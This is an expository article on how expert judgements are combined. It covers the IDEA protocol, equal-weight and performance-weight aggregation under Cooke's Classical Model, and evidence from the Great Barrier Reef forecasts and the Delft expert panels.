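# Mark Burgman and Anca Hanea on combining expert judgements

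## The problem of combining experts, and the IDEA protocol

Expert elicitation means asking specialists for numerical estimates when a decision must be made without adequate data. Biosecurity agencies use it to estimate how likely a pest is to cross a border, and conservation biologists use it to estimate how a threatened species is faring. The specialists usually disagree, sometimes by a factor of ten or more, but a risk model needs a single estimate with a single range of uncertainty. The method used to combine their answers can change the result a great deal.

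Mark Burgman and Anca Hanea have both spent much of their careers on this problem. Burgman, a conservation biologist and risk analyst, worked at the University of Melbourne and then directed the Centre for Environmental Policy at Imperial College London. Imperial's *Five minutes with Professor Mark Burgman* mentions models written for biosecurity, fisheries, power utilities and mining. Hanea, an applied mathematician at Melbourne's Centre of Excellence for Biosecurity Risk Analysis, connects the Melbourne work on weighting to Roger Cooke's Classical Model, which weights experts by their scores on questions whose answers the analyst knows or will soon know. Hanea trained at Delft University of Technology, the model's home, and Cooke supervised Hanea's doctoral thesis, *Algorithms for non-parametric bayesian belief nets* (2008). Hanea later wrote a long exposition of the Classical Model with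 Gabriela Nane of Delft.

Analysts consult several experts mainly because nobody knows how to pick the best one in advance. Hemming, Burgman and colleagues, in *A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol* (2017), review evidence that age, experience, publications and peer recommendations are very poor guides to who will estimate well. Past performance on closely related questions is the best guide, but analysts rarely have a record of it. A group almost always does as well as its most highly regarded member, or better. Burgman (2015), in *The wisdom of crowds revisited*, traces this idea to Aristotle and to Francis Galton's 1907 paper on a competition to guess the weight of an ox, in which butchers and farmers competed with people who had no special knowledge. Ewen, Canessa and colleagues (2026), in *Improving the use of expert opinion in disease risk analysis*,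 report that relying on a single figure, either from one expert or agreed by a group, is still current practice when conservationists assess the disease risks of moving animals.

### Talking until agreement, or applying a formula

There are two main ways to combine a group's answers. In behavioural aggregation, the experts talk until they agree on one answer. In mathematical aggregation, each expert gives a separate answer and a formula combines the answers.

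Hanea, Burgman and colleagues, in *The Value of Performance Weights and Discussion in Aggregated Expert Judgements* (2018), describe the risks of combining judgements through discussion and by formula. Discussion lets experts share knowledge and correct misunderstandings, but groups that seek agreement can become overconfident, move towards extreme positions or follow a dominant member. The experts in effect weight one another, and no outsider can check or repeat the weighting. A formula can be inspected, and anyone with the answers can run it again. But it combines whatever answers the experts give, including one from somebody who misread the question. Many users of formulas have also kept experts apart because they fear that discussion will make the experts' errors similar, and this removes the chance to discover the misreading.

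### The IDEA protocol

The IDEA protocol is meant to keep the useful part of a discussion and drop the pressure to agree. The letters stand for Investigate, Discuss, Estimate and Aggregate. The protocol grew out of requests from the Australian government for help with biosecurity decisions. The Melbourne researchers then refined it in a tournament begun in 2011 by a US intelligence research agency. *Investigate Discuss Estimate Aggregate for structured expert judgement* (Hanea, McBride and colleagues, 2017) describes this work, in which participants forecast political events.

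An exercise starts with recruitment, and Hemming and colleagues suggest 10 to 20 people. Their main criterion is that a person can understand the questions. They also look for variety in age, gender, cultural background, education and specialisation, as stand-ins for variety in ways of thinking. In an interview with Vorbach in *Structured Expert Judgment*, Hanea acknowledges how rough this is, saying of diversity that "we do not know exactly what that means".

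Each expert then investigates the questions alone and gives a first estimate in private. Experts may consult any source and talk to anyone outside the group, but they may not talk to each other. Hanea explains this step by saying that people anchor on numbers they have worked for. Anchoring, the tendency to stay close to whatever figure one has in mind, is normally a nuisance in elicitation, but here it helps because experts who have done the work need a solid argument before changing their estimate.

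Next the analyst plots all the estimates under code names, adds a group average, and sends the plots to everyone with the experts' comments. A facilitator then leads a discussion, in person or online, picking out contrasting answers and asking what could make the true value high or low. The experts try to settle what the question means, share evidence and test each other's reasoning, but they don't have to reach agreement. Hanea prefers to facilitate without knowing who is senior. She sometimes proposes an absurd number, because experts find it easier to explain why someone else's figure is ridiculous than to defend their own.

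After the discussion, each expert gives a second estimate, again privately and anonymously. An expert who agreed with the boss during the discussion can therefore keep their first estimate without the others knowing. A formula then combines the second estimates.

Hemming and colleagues illustrate the process with a question about the density of crown-of-thorns starfish, which eat coral, on one reef of the Great Barrier Reef. All the experts but one gave a best estimate of 0.50 or less, but the other estimate was so large that the group's mean was 10.16. After discussion, three experts revised their answers and the mean fell to 0.32. The true value was 0.14. This is a single question chosen to illustrate a method, and the median would have been 0.50 or less even without discussion. But discussion, unlike taking a median, gives the group a chance to find out whether the outlying expert misunderstood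 something or knew something the others didn't. For this reason, Hemming and colleagues advise against deleting outliers unless they are plainly impossible.

IDEA resembles the older Delphi method, in which experts also answer over several rounds and receive feedback in between. In a traditional Delphi exercise, the experts stay anonymous and communicate only through a facilitator, originally with the aim of reaching consensus. Hanea and colleagues point out that answers in a Delphi exercise may converge without becoming more accurate, and that misunderstandings are hard to clear up when experts cannot question each other. IDEA adds open discussion and drops the aim of consensus. This reduces anonymity, because people often reveal which estimate is theirs when they argue for it. The second round of estimates is anonymous to limit the harm this does.

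The protocol does not prescribe a formula for combining judgements. Most users have averaged them, but they can also use medians or performance-based weights, as in the Classical Model. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), a recent application, describes using the median to summarise the first round so that outliers have less influence. The evidence concerns individual steps rather than whole protocols. In *Uncertainty Quantification with Experts*, Hanea, Hemming and Nane (2021) say they know of no well-powered experiment that compares IDEA with the Classical Model and SHELF, an established protocol built on behavioural aggregation.

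### Asking for the bounds first

For quantities, such as a number of starfish, IDEA uses four questions in a fixed order:

1. What is the lowest plausible value?
2. What is the highest plausible value?
3. What is your best estimate?
4. How confident are you, in per cent, that the true value lies between your lowest and highest values?

The order matters because of anchoring. Experts who start with a best estimate tend to add a little on either side of it, which makes their intervals too narrow. Starting with the extremes makes them consider what evidence would support a very low or a very high value. The word "plausible" discourages uninformative answers, such as a probability between 0 and 1.

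The fourth question leaves experts free to choose their own level of confidence, usually between 50% and 100%. (Below 50%, an expert would be claiming that the truth probably lies outside the interval.) The analyst then stretches or shrinks all the intervals to a common level, often 80%. If *L* is the lowest value, *B* the best estimate, *C* the stated confidence and *S* the common level, the new lower bound is

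*B* − (*B* − *L*) × *S*/*C*

and the upper bound follows in the same way. Suppose an expert gives 20 as the lowest value, 110 as the highest and 50 as the best estimate, with 60% confidence. At 80% the distances from 50 grow by a third, and the interval becomes 10 to 130. Participants often wonder why they choose a level at all if the analyst is going to change it. Hemming and colleagues answer with an earlier experiment, in which experts were less overconfident when they set the level themselves, even after this adjustment.

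To estimate the probability of an event, experts using IDEA answer three questions, giving the lowest plausible probability, the highest, and their best estimate. IDEA omits a fourth question because it would require experts to say how confident they are in their own degree of belief, which most people find baffling.

The bounds are harder to justify here. If the event is one of a kind, such as a particular government releasing a particular prisoner by a given date, there is no true probability for the interval to contain. Users of IDEA still ask for the bounds to make experts think harder about their best estimates, then usually score and combine only those estimates. Hanea, Hemming and Nane call the benefit "a sensible but insufficiently tested intuition".

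### Accuracy, calibration and informativeness

To find out whether any of this helps, researchers need to score judgements, and a judgement can be good in more than one way.

Accuracy is closeness to the truth. For event probabilities, it is usually measured with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it did not. A forecaster who gives an event a probability of 0.8 scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if it happens and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it does not. Lower scores are better, and someone who always answers 0.5 scores 0.25. Hanea and colleagues add the squared differences for both outcomes, "happens" and "does not happen", which doubles every score, so their scale runs from 0 to 2 and someone who always answers 0.5 scores 0.5. It is safest to compare forecasters on the same questions, because everyone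 tends to score better on easy ones.

Calibration is a match between stated confidence and the record over many questions. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives events a 70% chance, about 70% of them happen. Interval calibration compares the share of an expert's intervals that contain the true value with the expert's stated confidence. If an expert gives ten 80% intervals, about eight should contain the true value. If only five do, the expert looks overconfident. *Aggregating multiple probability intervals to improve calibration* lists overconfidence in interval estimates among the most pervasive findings in the field. Ten questions is a small sample, however, and a perfectly calibrated expert would capture the true value in all ten about one time in nine by luck, and would then look underconfident.

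Informativeness is how far a judgement narrows down the possible answers. An expert who puts every animal population between zero and a billion will always include the true number, but the intervals are too wide to be useful. A narrow interval, however, does not show that an expert knows more. Hanea and colleagues studied tournament participants who had answered at least 20 questions and found very little relation between the width of their intervals and the accuracy or calibration of their forecasts.

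### "Equal weights" is more than one rule

The simplest formula weights every expert equally, but there are at least two ways to do that with intervals, and they can give very different answers. For example, two experts might give 90% intervals of 0 to 10 and 20 to 30 for the same quantity.

Quantile averaging takes the mean of the lower bounds, the mean of the best estimates and the mean of the upper bounds. The combined interval is 10 to 20.

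A linear pool averages the experts' whole probability distributions instead. For any value *x*, the pooled probability that the quantity is below *x* is the average of the experts' probabilities:

*F*(*x*) = ½*F*₁(*x*) + ½*F*₂(*x*)

Half of the pooled probability therefore lies around the first expert's range and half around the second's, and the combined 90% interval runs from roughly 0 to 30. Pooling puts at most 5% of the probability in the gap between 10 and 20, because each expert thought the truth was very unlikely to lie there, whereas quantile averaging puts 90% there.

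Cooke (2022), in *Averaging quantiles, variance shrinkage, and overconfidence*, explains why the two rules give different results. The width of the quantile-averaged interval is the average of the experts' widths, however far apart the experts are. If the second expert's interval were 200 to 210, the combined interval would be 100 to 110, still only 10 wide. In the linear pool, disagreement adds to the uncertainty, because the variance of the pool equals the average of the experts' variances plus the variance of their means. With means of 5 and 25, the variance of the means is 100, while each expert's own variance is about 9 if their distributions are bell-shaped.

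Cooke also tried both rules on 49 professional expert panels. A statistical test at the 5% level rejected the calibration of the quantile averages in 28 panels and of the equally weighted linear pools in two. The quantile averages were about twice as informative on Cooke's measure, but that is of doubtful value when their intervals miss the truth too often.

The linear pool also has drawbacks. TU Delft OpenCourseWare's *More on averaging quantiles* gives an invented example in which one expert puts a dike's chance of failure between 2% and 10% and another puts it between 75% and 90%. The equally weighted pool runs from 2% to 90%, which reflects the disagreement but is of little use to whoever has to decide about the dike. The pool also requires a full distribution from each expert, so an analyst who has only three numbers must make assumptions to fill in the rest. According to *Is It Better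 to Average Probabilities or Quantiles?*, which includes a comparison on economic forecasts, the linear pool and quantile averaging always give the same mean, and quantile averaging may forecast better even when the pool is already overconfident.

Hemming and colleagues knew of the criticism and called for more research, but kept quantile averaging as their default because it is quick, participants understand it and it needs no assumed distribution. The issue hardly arises for yes-or-no events, because each expert's best estimate is a single probability and both rules average these probabilities. For quantities, a finding that "equal weights" did well or badly means little unless we know which of the two averages the researchers used.

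## Great Barrier Reef forecasts: equal weights against earned weights

*Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol* (2018), by Hemming, Walshe and colleagues including Hanea and Burgman, tested IDEA on forecasts about the Great Barrier Reef. In early 2016 the researchers invited 305 people, and 76 completed the first round. Most were ecologists, but others included epidemiologists, fisheries managers and physicists. The researchers assigned them at random to eight groups of nine or ten. Eighteen then withdrew, and the other 58 completed the second round in groups of five to nine. Apart from an opening teleconference, the five-week exercise ran by email.

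The 14 questions concerned quantities that monitoring programmes would soon measure. Participants estimated, for example, how many of 24 reefs would show bleaching, how much water the Burdekin River would discharge and how windy it would be at Davies Reef. The answers became available between May and October 2016. The researchers dropped a question about stranded turtles, leaving 13, because the data collection method changed during the study.

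Since the questions used different units, the researchers put all the best estimates for a question on a scale from 0 (the lowest anyone gave) to 1 (the highest), and placed the true value on the same scale. If *x* is the true value and *b* the estimate, the error is

|log₁₀((*x* + 1)/(*b* + 1))|

averaged over the questions. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and the worst possible score is about 0.3. One wild estimate stretches the scale for everybody, so the measure mostly picks up large errors and hardly separates people who were all fairly close.

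### What discussion and averaging added

Participants were reluctant to change their minds. Of the 58 who stayed, 44 revised at least one best estimate, but the median participant revised only three of the 13. Of the 44 who made revisions, 36 became more accurate overall, and typically about two thirds of a person's changes were improvements. Some of the largest gains came from correcting mistakes, as when one participant lowered a forecast of 60 starfish per survey tow to 0.6.

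The groups gained less, though with quantile averaging six of the eight became more accurate and the median group error fell from 0.031 to 0.027. The groups' 80% intervals contained the true value 69% of the time before discussion and 77% afterwards, a gain of one question out of 13. But when a group's average moved, it moved closer to the truth only 52% of the time, so a few large corrections probably account for most of the drop in error. The study had no control group, so some of the improvement may have come from asking people to think again rather than from feedback or discussion.

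Averaging made a bigger difference than discussion. In the second round, the median individual's error was 0.035 and the median group's was 0.027, and six of the eight groups were more accurate than three quarters of the individuals. The groups also varied much less, so a manager who consulted one of them ran less risk of getting a very bad answer. Averaging all 58 people gave an error of 0.029, no better than that of a typical group of five to nine.

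Some individuals beat their groups, but Hemming and colleagues found no useful way to identify them beforehand. Age, affiliation, nationality and previous experience of advising on the reef made no clear difference. Neither years of experience nor self-rated knowledge correlated significantly with accuracy. Participants had also nominated colleagues as experts or knowledgeable novices. Thirteen nominated experts and six nominated novices took part, too few for a firm comparison, but nobody had nominated the most accurate and best calibrated participants.

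The clearest difference was between men and women. Women's 80% intervals contained the truth 81% of the time, compared with 61% for men's. Women's best estimates were also slightly more accurate, though their intervals were somewhat wider. Yet participants had nominated 85 men and only 37 women as experts. The researchers had not expected men's and women's forecasts to differ in this way, and because they compared many characteristics, the result could be due to chance. But they point out that other studies have also found men to be more overconfident.

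### Status and the case for diverse groups

Burgman, McBride and colleagues had looked at reputation more directly in an earlier study, *Expert Status and Performance* (2011). They ran six workshops in Australia and New Zealand with 123 experts in fields such as medicine, animal health and ecology. After brief introductions, the experts privately rated themselves and one another from 0 to 10 on how well they expected each person to do on test questions. They then answered five to ten questions, discussed their answers and answered again.

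The experts agreed closely about who would do well. Across all workshops, the correlation between people's ratings of themselves and their colleagues' ratings of them was 0.85, even though some participants had only just met. Colleagues tended to give higher ratings to people with more years of experience. But the ratings predicted accuracy poorly, and none of the twelve correlations between ratings and accuracy (six workshops, two rounds) was statistically significant.

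The data fit a weak relationship between status and accuracy about as well as they fit none. In nine of the twelve comparisons, people with higher ratings were at least slightly more accurate, and the workshops were small. With 20 participants, a correlation has to reach about 0.44 to be significant, and the correlation in one workshop of that size fell just short. A weak relationship would still be of little use for choosing a single adviser.

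In five of the six workshops, the group average did about as well as, or better than, the most highly regarded member. But Burgman and colleagues compared the group's average after discussion with that member's answers from before the discussion, so the comparison combines the benefits of averaging and discussion.

The researchers use these results to argue for broad and diverse groups. If nobody can tell in advance who will estimate well, strict entry requirements will exclude some of the best forecasters and leave a panel of people with similar training, who may make similar mistakes. A varied group brings more information, and its members' errors are more likely to cancel out. But Hemming, Hanea and colleagues (2020) acknowledge in *Weighting and aggregating expert ecological judgments* that many people distrust an average that includes participants with modest credentials, and that a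 diverse group can produce a range too wide to be useful.

Both studies show that credentials are an unreliable guide to accuracy and that a group's average estimate is more accurate than a typical member's. Neither study compared diverse groups with uniform ones, so the claim that diversity itself improves a group's estimates rests on statistical reasoning and other research.

Burgman and colleagues also concluded that every workshop had at least one person who was consistently fairly accurate, and that the only way to find that person was to test everyone. Once an analyst has test results, continuing to give every expert the same weight seems wasteful.

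### How the Classical Model sets the weights

Cooke's Classical Model weights experts by their results on a set of calibration questions. For each of these questions, and for each question that matters to the decision, experts give a 5% quantile (a number they think the true value has a 5% chance of falling below), a 50% quantile (the median) and a 95% quantile. Hanea and Nane (2021) explain the calculations in *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model*. They recommend at least 15 calibration questions for a workshop of a day or more, whereas Cooke originally suggested eight to ten.

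An expert's three numbers divide the possible values into four bins. If the expert is well calibrated, then over many questions 5% of the true values will fall in the lowest bin, 45% in the next, 45% in the third and 5% in the highest. The analyst counts how many actually fell in each and calculates

2*N* × Σ *s* ln(*s*/*p*)

where *N* is the number of calibration questions, *s* is the observed share in a bin, *p* is the expected share, and the sum runs over the four bins. The result is zero when the shares match exactly and grows as they diverge. The analyst then looks it up in a chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom to get a p-value, roughly the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance. This p-value is the expert's statistical accuracy. Analysts often call an expert statistically inaccurate if it is below 0.05.

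Suppose two experts each answer ten calibration questions. Expert A's counts in the four bins are 1, 4, 4 and 1. The sum is 0.044, the statistic is 20 × 0.044 = 0.89, and the p-value is about 0.83. This is the highest possible score with ten questions, because a score of 1 would require half a true value in each outer bin. Expert B's counts are 3, 2, 2 and 3, so six of the ten true values fell outside B's 90% intervals. The sum is 0.751, the statistic is 15.0, and the p-value is about 0.002.

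The second measure, the information score, compares the expert's distribution with a flat one. For each question, the analyst takes the range from the lowest to the highest value that any expert gave, including the true value if it is known, and usually adds 10% at each end. If *r* is the fraction of this range that a bin covers, the score is

Σ *p* ln(*p*/*r*)

and the analyst averages it over the questions. (For ranges that span several orders of magnitude, the analyst uses a logarithmic scale.) An expert who spreads probability evenly over the whole range scores zero, and one who concentrates it scores more.

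Experts can have similar information scores even when their intervals differ greatly in width. Hanea and Nane give an example on a scale from 0 to 100. An expert with quantiles of 40, 50 and 60 scores 1.14, and an expert with quantiles of 15, 17 and 75 scores 1.15, although the second interval is three times as wide. The second expert scores as high because they put 45% of the probability between 15 and 17, which is far from a flat distribution.

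An expert's weight is proportional to statistical accuracy multiplied by information. Suppose expert A scores about 0.83 for statistical accuracy and 1 for information, and expert B scores about 0.002 and 2. Their products are about 0.83 and 0.004, so B gets less than 1% of the weight. Narrower distributions would raise B's information score, but not enough to make up for poor statistical accuracy. Information scores ranged only from 0.25 to 3.81 among 322 experts in Cooke's collection of panels, while statistical accuracy can differ by a factor of a thousand or more.

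The analyst then uses the weights to combine the experts' distributions in a linear pool. In the optimised version, the analyst also sets a cut-off for statistical accuracy and gives zero weight to anyone below it. To choose the cut-off, the analyst tries each expert's accuracy score in turn, scores the resulting pool on the calibration questions as though it were another expert, and keeps the cut-off that gives the best combined score. The weights can be "global", the same for every question, or "item" weights, which give an expert more influence on questions where their distribution is more informative.

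Optimisation often gives weight to only one or two experts, which makes some analysts uneasy. Hanea and Nane reply that the others still help set the range of possible values. In a study of ice sheets, removing an expert who had zero weight cut the pool's statistical accuracy from 0.7 to 0.3.

### Applying the weights to the reef forecasts

In their 2020 paper, Hemming and colleagues reanalysed the second-round estimates of the 58 reef participants, treating the 13 questions as calibration questions. They rescaled the intervals to 90%, read the bounds as 5% and 95% quantiles, and read the best estimates as medians. Both readings were assumptions, because IDEA does not specify what kind of "best" estimate participants should give or how they should divide the probability outside the interval between its two sides.

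Only 23 of the 58 were statistically accurate. The researchers then used several methods to combine the estimates within each of the eight groups. The combined score below is statistical accuracy multiplied by information, and all figures are medians across the groups.

| Rule | Combined score | Statistical accuracy | Information | True values inside 90% intervals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantile averaging | 0.14 | 0.10 | 1.51 | 77% |
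| Equally weighted linear pool | 0.41 | 0.36 | 1.14 | 85% |
| Optimised global weights | 0.50 | 0.36 | about 1.6 | 85% |
| Optimised item weights | 0.60 | 0.36 | about 1.6 | 85% |

The largest difference is between the two ways of weighting experts equally. Quantile averaging produced narrow intervals that missed the truth too often. Switching to an equally weighted linear pool nearly tripled the combined score and required no calibration questions.

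Performance weights raised the score further, entirely by narrowing the distributions. Median statistical accuracy was the same as in the equally weighted pool. The intervals shrank by about 10% of the range of answers and contained the true value just as often, so a manager could rule out more possibilities without losing reliability.

The best estimates did not benefit in the same way. Under every rule, the median group was more accurate than the median individual, but some groups with optimised weights were less accurate than the median individual. Hemming and colleagues point out that the Classical Model was not designed to improve single best estimates. Another plausible reason is that when a group of five to nine people relies on one or two of them, it loses much of the cancelling of errors that made the average accurate.

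### When the two kinds of score disagree

IDEA users normally score interval calibration, which ignores where in the interval the true value falls. The Classical Model's measure takes this into account. Among the 58 participants, the two measures were strongly correlated (0.84), but some people did well on one and failed the other.

Hemming and colleagues give an extreme example of an expert whose median is exactly right on nine questions out of ten. On the tenth, the true value falls below the expert's 90% interval. By convention, a true value equal to the median counts in the second bin, so the expert's counts are 1, 9, 0 and 0. Nine of the ten intervals contain the truth, which is perfect calibration for 90% intervals, but the expert's statistical accuracy is 0.003, so the expert would get almost no weight.

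Hanea and Nane compare two experts who give identical answers, except that one has four medians exactly right. The more accurate expert gets a calibration score of 0.39 and the other gets 0.83. Hanea and Nane consider both well calibrated and warn against reading much into such differences, partly because the chi-square distribution is only a rough approximation with ten questions. But the weights are proportional to the scores, so if the two experts had equal information scores, the more accurate one would get less than half the weight of the other.

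Outside such special cases, the Classical Model's stricter test is useful because it can detect experts whose medians are nearly always too high. A model that draws random values from such an expert's distributions will be biased, even if the intervals usually contain the truth. Hemming and colleagues therefore suggest the Classical Model's scores for distributions that feed into a simulation, and IDEA's measures when a manager will use the best estimate and the bounds directly, for instance to see whether a decision would change in a bad case.

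Answers of zero caused a more practical problem. On questions about counts, some participants gave zero as both their lowest value and their best estimate. The Classical Model assumes a continuous distribution, in which two quantiles cannot be equal, so the researchers replaced the zeros with very small numbers, such as 0.00001 for a lower bound. On two questions the true value was zero, which fell just below the altered bounds and counted as a miss, even for participants whose original intervals had included zero.

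When the researchers corrected for this, the median statistical accuracy rose above 0.53 for every rule except quantile averaging, and the 90% intervals of most linear pools contained the truth 90% of the time. The intervals from quantile averaging still contained it only about 76% of the time, so the zeros do not explain that rule's overconfidence. Hemming and colleagues advise against using such counts as calibration questions. That advice is awkward for ecology, where counts of zero are common.

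The most serious limitation is that the comparison was in-sample, meaning that the same 13 questions were used to set the weights and to test them. This favoured the optimised rules, because the analyst had chosen their cut-offs to give the best score on those questions. The eight groups were also not independent tests, since they all answered the same questions about one reef in one year. Hemming and colleagues call the improvement modest and say it is not guaranteed elsewhere. To test whether earned weights help on other questions, researchers have to leave some calibration questions out when setting the weights, as Cooke and others have done with the professional panels.

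## Cooke's expert panels: do weights, numbers and diversity help on new questions?

To test earned weights on new questions, researchers need many panels that answered questions with known answers (calibration questions). Their main source is the TU Delft database, which Cooke and Louis Goossens published in 2008 with 45 studies that clients had commissioned by 2006. These early studies each had 4 to 77 experts and 5 to 55 calibration questions. Later studies are more alike and better documented. In *Wisdom or Madness*, Cooke (2025) counts 107 panels, averaging 11 experts and 14 calibration questions each. Their subjects include nuclear safety, volcanoes, food-borne disease and ice sheets.

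Most of these experts judged their own uncertainty poorly. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, report that about three quarters of the 530 experts in 49 panels from after 2006 were statistically inaccurate at the 5% level. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, found that in 33 panels from between 2006 and 2015, the best expert's statistical accuracy was typically 890,000 times that of the worst expert in the same panel.

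In-sample, performance weights beat the equally weighted linear pool on combined score in 32 of those 33 studies. The performance-weighted pool typically scored 3.4 times as high as the equally weighted one, and even the single best expert typically scored 1.8 times as high. But in-sample results are weak evidence of how the weights would do on other questions.

### Leaving questions out

Ideally, researchers would test the weighted pool against the true answers to the client's questions, but those answers seldom become known. They therefore use cross-validation, setting the weights on some of the calibration questions and testing the weighted pool on the rest.

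Robert Clemen first raised doubts about the Classical Model's out-of-sample performance in 2008. He left out one question at a time, recalculated the weights and used them to predict the missing answer. Performance weights won in 9 of 14 studies, but chance alone would produce a result at least that good about one time in five. Two later analyses by Lin and Cheng used the same approach on more studies. Only one found a significant advantage for performance weights.

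Cooke (2013), in *Validating Expert Judgment with the Classical Model*, replied that leaving out one question at a time is biased against performance weights. In Cooke's example, one expert gives a coin an 80% chance of landing heads and another gives it 20%. The coin lands heads and tails equally often, so the experts earn equal weights and their pool gives heads 50%. If the analyst leaves out one tail, the remaining tosses include one more head than tails. The first expert now gets four times the weight of the second, and the pool gives heads

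0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68

The pool therefore gives only a 32% chance to the tail that the analyst left out. Leaving out a head biases the pool against heads in the same way, because the weights always shift towards whoever did worse on the left-out question.

The coin example uses a simpler weighting rule than the Classical Model, but removing one question can also change the Classical Model's weights a lot. In a study of atmospheric dispersion with 23 calibration questions, one expert's weight ranged from 0.41 to 1 depending on which question the analyst removed.

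Later tests held out several questions at a time. Cooke split the questions from 13 panels in half, set the weights on each half and tested them on the other. Justin Eggstaff and colleagues tried every split of the questions in 62 studies. Colson and Cooke corrected errors in Eggstaff's code and applied it to the 33 newer panels. They preferred to set the weights on 80% of the questions, because weights based on fewer were unstable. With ten questions, this means setting the weights on eight, testing on two, and averaging the scores over all 45 ways of choosing the two.

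| How the researchers split the questions | Comparisons | Wins for performance weights |
|---|---|---|
| One left out at a time | 14 | 9 |
| Halves | 26, from 13 panels | 20 |
| Every possible split | 62 | 45 |
| 80% to set weights, 20% to test (2006–2015) | 33 | 26 |
| 80% to set weights, 20% to test (all after 2006) | 49 | 42 |

The rows share many panels, so their wins cannot be added. Hanea and others correctly cite a total of 54 wins in 73 studies. Colson and Cooke reached this count by combining 23 wins in their own 33 panels with 31 wins in 40 of Eggstaff's, after dropping panels that appeared in both sets and panels that Eggstaff had divided into parts. Their own panels contribute 23 wins here rather than 26 because this count averages over training sets of every size, including very small ones. If the two methods were equally good, a result at least this lopsided would occur about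 once in 40,000 times.

Performance weights had a much smaller advantage out of sample than in-sample. With the 80% split, the combined score of the performance-weighted pool was typically 1.4 times that of the equally weighted pool, compared with 3.4 times in-sample. Results varied between panels, and in one study of San Diego, performance weights did worse than equal weights at every split size. Performance weights helped most in panels whose best expert was very well calibrated. The number of experts and the number of calibration questions made no clear difference.

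Performance weights beat equal weights by giving narrower distributions. Across the 49 panels, their average statistical accuracy on the held-out questions was 0.43, compared with 0.54 for equal weights, but in Colson and Cooke's 33 panels the information score of performance weights was about twice as high. It is hard to judge from two test questions whether the narrower distributions justify the lower accuracy. A pool whose 90% interval misses one of the two still scores about 0.19 for statistical accuracy, so such a short test penalises overconfidence only lightly while giving narrow distributions full credit. However, performance weights also won in 22 of the 33 panels when half of the questions were left for testing, so the short test cannot explain the whole advantage.

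### Are some experts reliably better?

Bolger and Rowe (2015) made a more basic objection in *The Aggregation of Expert Judgment*. As Hanea and colleagues summarise it, stable differences between experts are too hard to measure to base weights on. An expert may do well on ten questions because the questions happened to suit them, or badly because they were tired. In a follow-up the same year, Bolger and Rowe argued that only experiments could settle whether unequal weights are useful.

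Marti, Mazzuchi and Cooke responded by testing whether luck could explain the differences. For each calibration question, a computer shuffles the answers among the members of a panel. A "scrambled expert" might have one member's answer to the first question and another's to the second. If only luck separates the members, it does not matter who gave which answer, and the real panel should look like its scrambled versions. If some members are reliably good and others reliably bad, shuffling mixes their answers and removes the extremes.

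Cooke and colleagues scrambled each of the 49 panels 1,000 times. If luck alone explained the results, the real panel's average statistical accuracy should exceed that of 95% of its scrambled versions in two or three panels, but it did so in 20. The worst experts stood out from the scrambled panels even more clearly than the best ones, which suggests that testing is useful partly because it identifies people to exclude. Cooke and colleagues estimate that luck alone may still be enough to explain the results in about a fifth of the panels.

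This is strong evidence that experts differ in ways that last at least from one calibration question to the next. Cooke and colleagues also argue that rejecting luck as the explanation means rejecting the view that equal weights are at least as good as performance weights. That does not follow, because experts may differ reliably while a dozen questions measure the differences too roughly to produce useful weights, which is close to Bolger and Rowe's objection. A 2018 study of ice sheets, with 20 experts and 16 calibration questions, shows how rough the measurement can be. When the analysts set the weights using only 13 of the questions, eight experts received some weight in at least one of the 560 possible selections. For seven of those eight, the weight ranged from 0 to 1 depending on the selection.

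The scrambling test also cannot distinguish skill from a problem that affects an expert for a whole session, such as misunderstanding what a 5% quantile means. The case for using weights on new questions therefore still depends mainly on cross-validation.

Hanea, Burgman and their colleagues agree with Cooke about testing experts. They regard past performance as a useful guide and advise against weights based on anything else, such as self-ratings, colleagues' ratings or citation counts. But they also partly agree with Bolger and Rowe about the value of discussion, and they think the information experts gain by talking outweighs any extra similarity in their errors. They reject forced consensus so that the analyst can show real disagreements to the decision-maker.

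### Larger panels and more disagreement

In their 2021 review of elicitation methods, Hanea and colleagues conclude from simulations and experiments that five to 12 experts are enough for a fairly robust equally weighted estimate. A single outlier can distort a smaller group's estimate, and each person beyond 12 adds very little. In recent work, Cooke is more pessimistic about the value of adding experts, at least when the analyst averages single best estimates.

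Cooke selected the 40 panels with at least ten experts and ten calibration questions, which gave 698 experts and 10,189 forecasts. The error of a forecast *f* when the true value is *r* was

|*f* − *r*| / *r*

so a forecast of double the true value has an error of 1, or 100%. Averaging the experts' medians hardly helped. The error was only 0.009 lower, on average across panels, than the expected error of a randomly chosen member.

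A few huge errors explain much of this result. The averaged medians had a mean error of about 23,000 times the true value. Suppose the true value is 1, nine experts say 1, and a tenth says 1,000,001. The average forecast is 100,001, which is an error of 100,000. Picking one expert at random gives a perfect forecast 90% of the time and an error of a million 10% of the time, so the expected error is also 100,000. By this measure, averaging is no better than picking at random. The median of the ten forecasts would be exactly right.

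Underestimates cannot produce such large errors, since even a forecast of zero has an error of only 1. Dividing by very small true values also inflates the error. But even when Cooke left out questions with true values below 0.1, the average error kept growing as the number of forecasts increased. Statisticians call such distributions "fat-tailed" because extreme values occur often enough to stop the average from stabilizing.

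Larger panels had a weak tendency towards higher errors. A larger panel is more likely to include someone with an extreme answer, and a simple average offers little protection against it. But the panels answered different questions, so the correlation does not show how adding people to a particular panel would change its error. Members of larger panels had somewhat better statistical accuracy on average.

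Cooke counted two experts as agreeing on a question if their medians were both above or both below the true value. Panels with more disagreement also had better average statistical accuracy but larger percentage errors. None of these relationships was strong.

These results are a good reason not to average best estimates when some may be wrong by a factor of a thousand, but they are weak evidence against diverse groups. Cooke measured disagreement between answers and did not record whether the experts differed in age, gender, training or ways of thinking, the kinds of diversity that Burgman and colleagues recommend. The results do suggest why such diversity might be useful, because experts in the same panel tended to err in the same direction. The average correlation between experts in where the true values fell within their distributions was 0.39.

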